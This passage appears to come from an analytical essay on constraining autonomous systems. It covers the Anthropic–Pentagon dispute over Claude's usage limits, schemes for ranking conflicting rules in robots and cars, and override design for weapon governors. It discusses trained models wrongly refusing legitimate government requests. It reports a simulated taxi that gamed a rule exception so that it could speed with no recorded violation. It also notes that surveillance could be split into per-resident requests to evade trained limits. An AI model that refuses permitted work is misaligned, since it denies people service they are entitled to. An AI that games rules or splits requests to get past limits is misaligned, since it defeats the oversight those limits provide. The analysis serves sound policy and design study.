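A supplier's limit can halt an operation if it is built into the weapon, but not if it exists only in a contract. The depot drone's weapon stays locked until a person confirms the target. If the manufacturer had left out the lock and had the army promise in the contract never to fire without confirmation, the drone would fire whenever the sergeant told it to, even without confirmation, because a contract can't prevent a breach.

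Claude's two restrictions were of this kind. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the military's prompts. The military version of Claude recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. According to The Intercept, Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A supplier with so little information would have trouble discovering a breach, let alone proving one in court. The wording of the restrictions might also be disputed. If a model picks a hundred targets and an officer approves each one after two seconds, the two sides could argue for a long time about whether that is autonomous warfare.

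A supplier can instead train the model to refuse. This works even on a classified network where the supplier cannot see how the model is used, but the model may refuse the wrong things. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem, and there is no sign in the record that the agency was unhappy with the result. There would be no time to fix a similar refusal during an air raid.

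Testing before deployment catches common wrongful refusals more easily than rare ones. If a model wrongly refuses one request in 10,000, a test of 1,000 requests has about a 90% chance of missing the problem (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). Trained limits can also fail to block requests they should stop. An analyst could split the surveillance of a city into a separate request about each resident, and no single request would look like mass surveillance.

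The third method is to withdraw the service. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a customer within minutes, which a commander would fear. Anthropic could not do this to the Pentagon because, once the military or its contractor had a copy of Claude, the company could not access, change or shut it down. It could only decline to provide the next version.

Withdrawal is also crude, since it stops harmless work along with the forbidden use. The Pentagon found withdrawal disruptive when it tried to stop using Claude. It allowed six months for the change, and The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets, after Hegseth had announced the ban.

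### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims and set aside the designation under the older law, Section 3252. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. In 2012 the Pentagon said this risk came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin concluded Anthropic did not fit the definition. The government could no longer maintain that the company had a back door into deployed models, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

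She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Michael wrote in the memorandum justifying the designation that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Her ruling ended the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the final order left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier.

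The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read it to cover the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function, whether or not they meant harm. He accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

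Katsas answered the point about back doors by turning to future versions of Claude. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", which he took seriously.

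That danger is real, but it comes from trained refusals, whereas the Pentagon had demanded a change to the contract. Signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not have changed any of the model's responses. The government's lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon was worried Anthropic might secretly change the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". The best reply on the Pentagon's behalf is probably that a supplier's refusal to sign is evidence of how it will train the next version. That evidence is rather weak, because a company planning to sabotage its customer would have good reason to sign.

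The courts also disagreed about the motive. The appeals majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin thought the public criticism had turned a failed negotiation into a punishment. The timing doesn't show which view is right, because Amodei made both the refusal and the criticism in his statement of 26 February. Michael's memorandum supports Lin's view more strongly, though it also lists the contract terms as a source of risk.

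Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she read it to mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. On her reading, the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

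Her distinction between open and hidden limits matters in practice as well as in law. In Afghanistan, commanders could plan around the caveats that allied governments declared, but were surprised by the undeclared ones. A restriction written into a contract is clearly declared. If the government treats suppliers that announce their limits much like those that conceal them, suppliers have less reason to announce them.

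The majority's practical argument is harder for the dissent to answer. The Pentagon can stop buying Claude directly, but its contractors also build Claude into their own products. Finding every such use would have required what the court called a "granular inquiry" into each prime contractor, causing delay and expense. A narrower order might have covered only the systems where a refusal would endanger an operation. Lin found nothing in the record before her showing what less drastic measures the Pentagon had considered.

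Outside lawyers have mostly criticised the majority's reading of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats. CCIA, a technology industry association, criticises the decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors less certain about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Lawfare, in an analysis published before either ruling, granted that Claude posed some real vendor reliability problems but thought the designation went beyond what the law authorised.

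The two rulings are compatible, because the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The March designation under the 2018 law has stayed in force because the appeals court refused in April to suspend it, and granting a rehearing would not by itself lift it.

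### The terms other suppliers accepted

The Pentagon easily found replacements. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that the announcement described the purpose as "lawful operational use". The Miami Herald reported that some of these companies had active contracts, while others had only agreed to sign one.

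Companies that accepted that phrase did not necessarily give up every limit. One told reporters that its agreement required human oversight in certain situations (Altoona Mirror, 2026). OpenAI went further, telling The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound much like the restrictions over which Anthropic lost its contract.

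It is unclear whether OpenAI's clauses forbid anything that the law allows. If they do, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI what it had called intolerable from Anthropic, on the same day that it cut Anthropic off. If they don't, they add almost nothing to "all lawful uses". Amodei took the second view in a leaked memo to staff, calling the safety layer in OpenAI's deal "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

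The Intercept sued for the contracts and obtained more than 400 pages, but they don't settle the question. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's 27 February amendment. The released documents for Google and xAI, two of the four companies that signed the original agreements in July 2025, have no such section. That may mean very little, because OpenAI's section is in a contract for classified networks, and the government had not yet handed over Google's and xAI's contracts for those networks.

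The amendment also lets OpenAI place its engineers with military commands, including in combat theatres. These engineers might notice a forbidden use that Anthropic would have missed because it could not see the prompts. But they would also be helping the military use the system, which would make it awkward for them to police that use.

Two further documents show the Pentagon asking OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. Both parties said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision. It is reasonable for a customer to ask for fewer refusals as long as the model can still refuse what the law forbids. A commander who fears that a model will stop mid-operation should care more about its refusals than about the wording of a usage policy.

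Hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to reject all classified work, partly because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge, but Google signed anyway. Anthropic was entitled to refuse, and its refusal may have kept its own model out of some uses, but the Pentagon could take the same work to eight other companies. A supplier's limit restrains the military only while no capable competitor will sell without it. The Senate's draft defence bill would require human supervision and a way to intervene, and would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from.

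## Ranking rules that cannot all be obeyed

The Pentagon could end its dispute with Anthropic by changing suppliers, but a machine in the middle of a task has to act on the rules it already has. Sometimes it can't obey them all, as with the drone that ran short of fuel, so its designers have to decide in advance which rule it should break, and by how much.

Most methods for choosing a plan when the rules cannot all be obeyed replace yes-or-no rules with violation scores. A plan scores zero on a rule it obeys and higher the more seriously it breaks the rule. The software then compares the plans across all the rules, and different ways of comparing the same scores can lead to different choices.

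### Three plans for a blocked van

Suppose a parked lorry blocks the lane of a driverless van carrying glassware. The law forbids the van to cross the solid centre line, the company requires it to deliver on time, and the dispatcher supervising it would like it to avoid cobbled streets. The van can wait for the lorry to leave, take a detour over cobbles, or squeeze past with its wheels slightly over the line.

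| Plan | Law (metres over the line) | Company rule (minutes late) | Operator preference (hundreds of metres of cobbles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wait | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B: detour | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| C: squeeze past | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Under strict priority, the van compares the plans on the law first. It drops plan C, even though that plan would put the wheels only a hand's width over the line. Neither plan A nor plan B breaks the law, so the company rule decides between them, and the van takes the detour regardless of the cobbles.

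A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight for its layer and adds up the results, and the van picks the plan with the lowest total. With weights of 100 for the law, 10 for the company and 1 for the dispatcher, the totals are:

- Plan A: 100 × 0 + 10 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 40
- Plan B: 100 × 0 + 10 × 1 + 1 × 9 = 19
- Plan C: 100 × 0.1 + 10 × 0 + 1 × 0 = 10

The van now picks plan C and breaks the law. If the designer raises the law's weight to 1,000, plan C scores 100 and the van goes back to plan B. The van switches at a weight of 190, where both plans score 19.

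The designer could also keep strict priority but add a tolerance, so that the van ignores legal violations of up to 0.1 metres. All three plans then tie on the law, and the van picks plan C because it is the only one on time.

### How small numbers decide the choice

Strict priority avoids having to decide how many minutes of delay are worth a metre over the line, but it gives the lower layers very little influence. If plan A were 1.01 minutes late instead of 4, the van would still take the detour and shake the glassware over 900 metres of cobbles to save less than a second. Exact measurements almost never tie, so the dispatcher's preference would hardly ever affect the choice. The company could round delays to whole minutes, but that would amount to setting a tolerance.

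Weights let every layer count, but they also set an exchange rate between layers that the designer may never have stated. In the first weighted example, a metre over the line counts as much as ten minutes of delay. If an engineer starts recording line crossings in centimetres and forgets to change the weight, plan C's total jumps from 10 to 1,000 and the van takes the detour. Strict priority would give the same answer in either unit.

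A big enough gain can outweigh even a large legal penalty, which was Brutzman and colleagues' objection to reward-based methods. Alcaraz (2026) adds, in the doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, that if the reward has no upper limit, no penalty is sure to prevent a violation. Limiting the other scores helps. If delays never exceeded 60 minutes and cobbles never exceeded 5 kilometres, the lower layers could add at most 650 points. A legal weight above 6,500 would then rule out a ten-centimetre crossing whenever a lawful plan existed, though a one-centimetre crossing could still be chosen.

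Tolerances are useful when the scores are estimates. Alcaraz notes that software that learns from experience may estimate two equally good actions at 0.999 and 0.998, and strict priority would then discard one for no good reason. But a tolerance also gives the system standing permission to break the rule, much like Tesla's speed offset. In one of Alcaraz's tests, a simulated taxi with a tolerance of one violation cut across the pavement for a higher reward, while the strict version did not.

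Tolerances can also make a system's choices inconsistent. Suppose that route 1 crosses no line and is four minutes late, route 2 crosses a line by 0.1 metres and is two minutes late, and route 3 crosses it by 0.2 metres and is on time. If the software compares routes in pairs and ignores differences in crossing distance of up to 0.1 metres, route 2 beats route 1 and route 3 beats route 2, but route 1 beats route 3. The winner then depends on the order of the comparisons.

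Alcaraz's method avoids the circle by comparing every option with the best one available. Route 3's score is too far from route 1's, so the van takes route 2. If roadworks then close route 1, which the van wasn't going to use, route 2 becomes the most lawful option. Route 3 is now within the tolerance, so the van takes it and breaks the law by more than it would have on route 2. A fixed threshold, which treats every score up to 0.1 as zero, would avoid both problems.

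### Rulebooks

Both strict priority and weights require a designer to compare every rule with every other. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a method that lets the designer leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it at nuTonomy, a company that made self-driving cars.

In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. An outcome includes the movements of everyone on the road, not only the car's. No outcome is ruled out entirely, because a car with only terrible options still has to choose the least terrible one.

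Designers therefore have to think about how a car should break a rule as well as how it should obey it. If a speed-limit rule scores any breach as 1, a car that has to exceed the limit briefly has no reason to slow down again. Counting the seconds above the limit gives the car a reason to slow down. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy that the car transfers to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting somebody brakes as hard as possible.

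The rules stand in a pre-order, which is a ranking that may have gaps. Two rules can relate in three ways:

- One ranks above the other.
- They are equal in rank.
- They are incomparable, meaning that nobody has ranked one against the other.

Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* does better. If the ranking has no gaps or ties, this is the same as strict priority.

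Suppose the van's rulebook ranks the law above both the company rule and the dispatcher's preference, but does not rank those two against each other. Plans A and B beat plan C. Plan A does better on cobbles and plan B on punctuality, and no higher rule favors either plan, so the rulebook leaves the choice between them open.

Like incomparable rules, equal rules that disagree leave the choice open at first. Designers may later merge equal rules into a single score, for instance with a weighted sum, whereas they may rank incomparable rules in either order. They may also add a new rule, but only below all the existing ones. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these three changes reverses a preference the rulebook already had.

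The proof shows that rankings follow something like the narrowing rule. A legislature could write the first rulebook, a company could fill some of the gaps, and an operator could fill the rest. The dispatcher could then make the van choose plan A over plan B, but no permitted change would make it choose plan C. The guarantee does not cover a new law, which would have to go near the top and could reverse choices that the lower layers had already determined. A new law should be able to do this, but engineers would need to retest the whole rulebook.

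Rankings can also have consequences that are easy to miss when reading them. In one test, Censi and colleagues made a car's planning software treat two vehicles as having suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop.

With a single rule against collisions, scored by the car's speed at impact, the software steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake. The researchers then split the rule in two and gave avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault priority over avoiding those that would be somebody else's. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving on the wrong side, which made the crash faster but not the car's fault. A manufacturer that pays for crashes its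 cars cause has an interest in that ranking, which the people in the other vehicle may not share. Censi and colleagues do not want engineers to make such choices and call for national or global rules on safety and liability after a public debate.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for turning a rulebook into steering and braking commands. The method first completes the ranking, so that for any two rules, either one outranks the other or they have equal priority. The controller then tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes rules according to their priority and tries again, keeping each violation as small as it can. If a pedestrian steps into the road, for example, the car may leave its lane or drop below the minimum speed to avoid a collision. The controller never relaxes physical limits, such as the car's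 maximum braking.

The same software can grade a drive afterwards, failing the recorded trajectory if it can find another that does better under the ranking. An investigator could use this to check whether a car followed its declared priorities. The test would be unfair if the software used information the car didn't have at the time, such as which way the pedestrian was about to turn.

### Weighted rules for a cleaning robot

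A household robot has more time for trade-offs than a car about to crash, and can spread its rule violations over hours. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot with four weighted rules.

| Rule | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 |
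| Don't injure people or allow them to come to harm | 40,000 |

At each step, the robot may suspend any rule, which adds that rule's weight to the plan's total penalty. Each step of delay reduces the penalty for a violation by 1%, so the total stays finite even if a violation lasts forever. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected total penalty.

In one scenario, the robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will dry up in three steps. Waiting leaves the room dirty and incurs a penalty of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801, or about 2.97. Vacuuming the puddle would incur a penalty of 200, so the robot waits, and cleans the other room in the meantime if somebody makes a mess there.

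In another case, there is broken glass on the floor. Vacuuming it up would damage the robot, but leaving it there could injure a person, and there is a 12.5% chance at each step that someone walks in. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of 1 + 40,000 × 0.125, or 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass and accepts the damage, for a penalty of 200.

Finally, Kasenberg and Scheutz let the robot warn the person, who may be on the phone. There is an 80% chance the call will still be going on when the robot arrives, so the expected penalty for interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 3.96. The robot can then leave the glass on the floor forever, which adds a penalty of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. The total of 103.96 is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and never cleans up the glass.

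These decisions look sensible, but the last one depends on the discount for later violations. If each step counted 0.5% less than the one before instead of 1%, permanent dirt would add up to 200 and the whole plan to about 204. The robot would then damage itself to clean the floor. Few people who approved the four weights would expect a change of half a percentage point in another setting to reverse the result. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less at all.

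Under these weights, the robot would also protect itself from damage by letting a person take a one-off 0.4% risk of injury, though the scenarios don't show this. That risk carries a penalty of 160, which is less than the penalty for damage to the robot. Ranking injury in a class of its own would prevent this, and Kasenberg and Scheutz's framework allows for such classes, with weights settling conflicts only within a class. But the robot would then wreck itself to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of a cut finger. A designer who finds both results absurd probably needs a threshold below which a risk doesn't count, and would have to justify that threshold too.

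The time and memory the method needs also grow exponentially with the number of rules, so four rules are manageable but a full traffic code would not be.

### When the lawyers' conflict rules disagree

Lawyers dealt with conflicting rules long before engineers did, and they traditionally use three principles to resolve the conflicts. A rule from a higher authority overrides one from a lower authority, a specific rule overrides a general one, and a later rule overrides an earlier one. None of these principles requires scoring the rules.

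*Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) illustrates the principle about specific rules with an example from the philosopher John Horty. Table manners include a rule against eating with your fingers and a rule that you eat asparagus with your fingers. We don't know who made either rule or when, but the asparagus rule is more specific and clearly works as an exception.

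The principles can conflict, though. Suppose a warehouse manager orders robot 7 in January to carry solvent to the paint shop every afternoon, then in June bans robots from carrying solvent. Robot 7 should keep carrying the solvent if the more specific rule takes priority, but stop if the later one does. Ranking the rules by authority doesn't resolve the conflict because the same manager issued both.

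The right answer depends on why the manager issued the ban. If the ban followed a solvent fire, the manager surely meant to include robot 7. If it came in a batch of standard rules from an insurer, the manager may have forgotten about the January order. Under another legal maxim, a later general law does not displace an earlier specific one unless the lawmaker clearly intended it to. A robot that knows only the text and date of each rule can't tell which case it is in, so it should ask and leave the solvent where it is until it gets an answer.

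*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2024) presents a system of logic under which robot 7 would have to stop. In one example, somebody says you must help cook vegetables and later says you must not cook vegetables. The paper proves that the later ban cancels the whole duty. If the two instructions come in the opposite order, the duty to help becomes an exception to the ban.

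Olson and colleagues go further and call the principle about specific rules a red herring. They argue that many of the conflicts it seems to resolve are not conflicts. If you must cook on Monday but may not cook vegetables, you can obey both instructions by cooking something else. This is because a ban on an activity covers every form of it, while a duty to do the activity can be fulfilled by doing any one form.

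Engineers can usefully run that test before they rank anything, since it removes some conflicts without a ranking. But the preference for later rules suits the case Olson and colleagues had in mind, where one person keeps revising their instructions. It is less convincing for a large body of rules written by many people. If a host mentioned the exception for asparagus before the general rule about fingers, the general rule would cancel the exception simply because it came later.

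When rules from different layers conflict, the rule from the higher authority has to prevail. Otherwise, a sergeant could escape a brigade's general ban by issuing a later, more specific order. Preferring the later or more specific rule is safer within a layer, where the same authority could have made either rule.

### Jiminy and the smart home

In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019) reject even that fixed order. They do not want a machine to always put the law above the manufacturer's image, or the user's wishes above a regulator's guidelines. Their design represents each party with a software "avatar" that generates arguments from that party's rules. The machine then looks for a set of mutually consistent arguments.

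Their example is a smart home with cameras and air sensors, which detects a teenager smoking marijuana. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The avatars and sensors supply five arguments:

- **Parents:** this is bad behaviour, so the house should tell the parents, and once they know, it should not call the police.
- **Law:** this is illegal behaviour, so the house should call the police.
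- **Manufacturer:** the company should do good to its customers, so it should not report them unless the law requires it.
- **Child:** marijuana for medical use is not illegal behaviour.
- **Sensors:** the child is smoking for recreation.

The sensors' observation defeats the child's argument. Two consistent sets of arguments remain, one for calling the police and one against. To choose between them, the house compares the values behind each. In the example, the values from highest to lowest are legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. The case for calling the police rests on legality and health, while the case against rests on every value except legality.

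Liao and colleagues consider two ways to compare the sets of values. Under the "democratic" method, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality favors calling the police and outranks every value against it, so the house makes the call.

Under the "elitist" method, set A is at least as good as set B if some value in B ranks no higher than any value in A. Both sets here contain health, the lowest-ranked value, so they tie, and the house may either call the police or tell only the parents. The house's options therefore depend on which of the two definitions is used, even though everyone's arguments and values stay the same.

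The democratic method also brings back the fixed priority that Liao and colleagues wanted to avoid. Whenever only one side appeals to the top-ranked value, that side wins, so if legality is at the top, the side appealing to the law wins every such dispute. If the family could put autonomy at the top, the house would not call the police even where the law required it. Liao and colleagues suggest that certification authorities could supply the ranking for each type of machine, and that users might set it themselves for non-critical machines. Under the narrowing rule, users could not set the ranking themselves if doing so let them cancel a legal duty.

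One clear advantage of the design over a weighted sum is that the house can explain its decision. It can tell the parents that it called the police because smoking marijuana is illegal in their area, and that it rejected the medical defence because of what the sensors detected. A parent could then challenge a particular step, for example by asking how a camera could know why somebody was smoking.

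Alcaraz describes a later version of Jiminy that relies less on ranking. It first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter, then whether combining the parties' rules settles it. If neither does, it uses rules about which party should prevail in that context. This order seems better, since many apparent conflicts come from missing facts or overlooked exceptions.

### Rules with exceptions

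The child's medical defence is an example of defeasible reasoning, in which a rule holds unless an exception applies, and the exception may have its own exceptions. In Alcaraz's main example, vehicles may not stop on the road. Taxis are normally an exception because they have to pick people up, but the exception lapses if there is a parking space nearby.

The software starts with the facts that nothing defeats, removes whatever they defeat, and repeats this until nothing changes. If there is a parking space nearby, the taxi exception is removed and the ban on stopping applies. If there isn't one, the exception stands and the taxi may stop. A designer can therefore resolve many conflicts in advance without giving any rule a weight.

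Alcaraz combined these exceptions with strict priority in a simulated taxi that learned by trial and error to minimise its violations first and maximise its reward second. This worked as intended, except that in one version the taxi learned to exploit an exception. The speed limit did not apply to a taxi that was running late, and a taxi counted as late if it had a passenger in the evening. The taxi therefore waited until evening to collect its passenger so that it could drive fast.

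The taxi obeyed every rule as written, so its record showed no violations, and strict priority can't prevent this behavior. Alcaraz calls it "norm avoidance" and proposes ways to discourage it. Exceptions are safer if they depend on events the machine can't arrange, such as a call from a hospital. A human driver might try the same thing, but a dispatcher would probably question why a taxi was parked all afternoon.

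### Enforcing social, legal and ethical rules in a care robot

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) use exceptions to control a robot while it works. Their rules cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) concerns. A separate program monitors the robot's situation, works out which rules apply, and sends the robot tasks that replace the ones it had planned.

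They wrote nine rules for a robot that helps patients with diabetes to exercise and follow a diet. One of the rules tells the robot what to do when a patient stops exercising:

1. Show the next exercise after a minute.
2. Unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case encourage them.
3. Unless the robot has already encouraged them, in which case ask on the screen what they would like to do.
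4. Unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case suspend the session and alert a nurse.

The last applicable clause wins, but the software reaches a clause only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are true. So it checks for physical problems only when a patient has done too few repetitions and has already received encouragement. A patient who finishes every repetition but hurts a knee would get the next exercise a minute later. De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order to avoid needless interruptions, and they expect the robot's other software to handle severe problems. That may work, but it leaves the most important safety decision to software outside the system that ranks the rules.

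The legal rules have no automatic priority over the rest. The label "legal" describes a rule's subject, and the authors ordered the clauses separately for each rule. For example, the robot shares a patient's data with somebody who asks for it, unless the patient hasn't consented or the person has no authority to see it, in which case the robot refuses and explains why. The legal limit prevails because it comes last, and an author could accidentally weaken it by adding a clause about politeness after it.

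De Sanctis and colleagues try to remove all conflicts between separate rules before the robot starts work. Their tools can detect when two rules would give the same setting different values, and can check conditions such as never ordering the robot to open and close a door at the same time. This makes the robot's behaviour easier to predict than it would be with weights. But the robot has no general method for resolving a conflict that the checks missed, whereas a car with a complete rulebook could still fall back on its ranking.

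In 750 test cases with randomly chosen conditions, the program always issued the orders that the rules required. It took 76 milliseconds on average and never more than 104, which is fast enough for a robot that waits a minute between exercises. The tests show that the program follows its rules, but not that the rules are good. Four academic experts in computing-related fields reviewed the rules and prompted several changes, but a nurse or a patient might have noticed the problem with the knee.

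### From worked examples to working machines

Most of these schemes have never controlled a machine in ordinary use.

| Scheme | Where it has run |
|---|---|
| Rulebooks (Censi and colleagues) | nuTonomy's production code, and planning tests for a Renault Zoe |
| Relaxing rules by priority (Xiao and colleagues) | Driving scenarios in a software tool |
| Weighted rules (Kasenberg and Scheutz) | A simulated robot in two rooms |
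| Strict priority with a tolerance (Alcaraz) | A simulated taxi on a small grid |
| Later rules cancel earlier ones (Olson and colleagues) | Mathematical proofs |
| Jiminy (Liao and colleagues) | One worked example |
| Clauses with exceptions (De Sanctis and colleagues) | A small wheeled robot with simulated sensing and movement, and a proof of concept on a real robot |

Rulebooks have the best evidence of practical use. nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, for cars that drove themselves within a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They did not publish the company's exact rules or any figures on how well the cars followed them, so the code shows that engineers found the method workable but doesn't show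 whether it made the cars safer.

In every test, a single research team or company wrote and ranked all the rules, even when it gave different rules to imaginary parties. The van's three scores were easy to compare only because one person invented them. If a legislature, a company and an operator each wrote their own rules, they would use different words for the same thing, measure violations in different units and change their rules at different times.

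Ranking the layers would also leave some conflicts unresolved. In another of Censi and colleagues' examples, a car can avoid a collision only by crossing a double line, so it crosses, because the rule against collisions ranks higher. Both rules could easily come from the same traffic code. Putting the law above the company and the operator would not settle which rule the car should break, so somebody also has to rank the laws by what they protect. Censi and colleagues thought it was settled that human safety comes first, but that every other priority was open to discussion.

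## Who may override a constraint, and in which direction

A robot with a complete ranking of its rules can work out by itself which one to break. Designers can instead build in an override that leaves the decision to a person. A stop override lets a person block an action the system would otherwise take, as when the sergeant at the fuel depot recognises a water truck and tells the drone not to fire. A release override lets a person authorise an action the system's constraints forbid, such as firing on a truck 800 metres from the fence.

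Official definitions can blur the difference between a command to stop a drone and a command to release it. Devitt quotes Directive 3000.09, whose definition of an autonomous weapon includes weapons "designed to allow operators to override operation of the weapon system". That wording could cover either command. Under the narrowing rule, any operator may stop the drone but none may release it.

### One person to stop, two to release

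Arkin and colleagues designed a program called a responsibility advisor to work alongside their ethical governor. Before a mission, it shows the operator the rules that require or forbid force and records that the operator accepts them. During the mission, it is also meant to manage overrides, which reverse a yes-or-no setting, called permission to fire, that the governor controls.

| Governor's setting | Operator override | Result | Meaning |
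|---|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire | The governor's refusal stands |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire | Release override |
| May fire | No | Can fire | The governor's permission stands |
| May fire | Yes | Cannot fire | Stop override |

One operator can stop the weapon immediately from the console, without a second person's approval or any explanation beforehand. The advisor displays the orders that the operator is neglecting, but the operator doesn't have to read them before stopping the weapon.

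A release takes much longer. The advisor lists every rule that the shot would break, explains why, and adds any expert opinions on similar cases. The operator must tick off each violation to acknowledge it, and may lift some rules while leaving others in force. Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must then authorise the release with codes. The advisor logs the override and immediately notifies higher authorities, as well as legal counsel in the US military and international authorities. Even after a release, the software keeps checking the rules. If a shot would break one, it warns the operator, who must pull the trigger a second time to fire.

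Arkin and colleagues adapted the two-person requirement from the Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Safety Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2007). That guide requires two separate messages, in the right order, before any unmanned weapon fires, but one person may send both. The department's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) keeps this requirement and gives a two-action kill switch as an example of good design. Requiring two actions prevents accidents, such as someone bumping a button, but only a second person can prevent a deliberate bad decision.

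The newer guide also recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own command link. Otherwise, the fault that makes a drone attack the wrong truck might also prevent the abort command from working.

### Whether to allow a release at all

The argument for a release override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that soldiers and statesmen may have to override the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe". He thought they still violate people's rights when they do this and must bear the guilt. Arkin and colleagues want the robot to obey the law whatever the consequences and leave any decision to override it to humans. Once people release the weapon, Arkin and colleagues treat it as an extension of the soldier and hold those who released it responsible for what it does.

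Arkin and colleagues generally advised against using their own procedure and thought it might be wise to leave it out of the design, so that the system could only err by not firing. Under the Department of Defense's 2021 guide, which comes close to leaving out such a procedure, an unmanned system should reject and report any command that would violate its predefined rules.

The harm from leaving out the override depends on what other options the commander has. If the governor wrongly blocks an attack by one drone, the brigade can often send a crewed aircraft or wait for better information. If it wrongly blocks a ship's only defensive gun, the crew may have no alternative.

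If designers include a release, they also need to decide whose approval counts. A sergeant's immediate superior might be a lieutenant, who has no authority to lift the government's ban on firing across a border. Requiring a second code doesn't help if neither person has that authority. The governor already labels each rule with its origin, so the advisor could send each request to whoever can change the rule. If the request were to break the law, the advisor would have no one to send it to.

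Changing a rule in this way is an amendment by the authority that made it, and it fits the narrowing rule. Only two cases of a true release override remain: breaking the law, and acting in an emergency when the right authority can't be reached. The emergency case is easier to defend than breaking the law, provided that the institution made the rule and has said in advance who may act in its place.

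### How a stop can turn into a release

The table of permissions uses exclusive-or, a logical operation that gives "true" when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Arkin and colleagues do not say how long an override lasts. If a stop stays in force, the operation has a dangerous flaw that the paper does not discuss. The analysis below is an inference from the table's logic.

Suppose the governor permits a shot at a truck 400 metres from the fence, and the sergeant uses the override to stop it. A minute later the truck parks beside a clinic, and the governor changes its setting to "do not fire". The sergeant's override is still on and reverses the new setting, so the result becomes "can fire" even though the sergeant meant to stop the shot and the governor now prohibits it.

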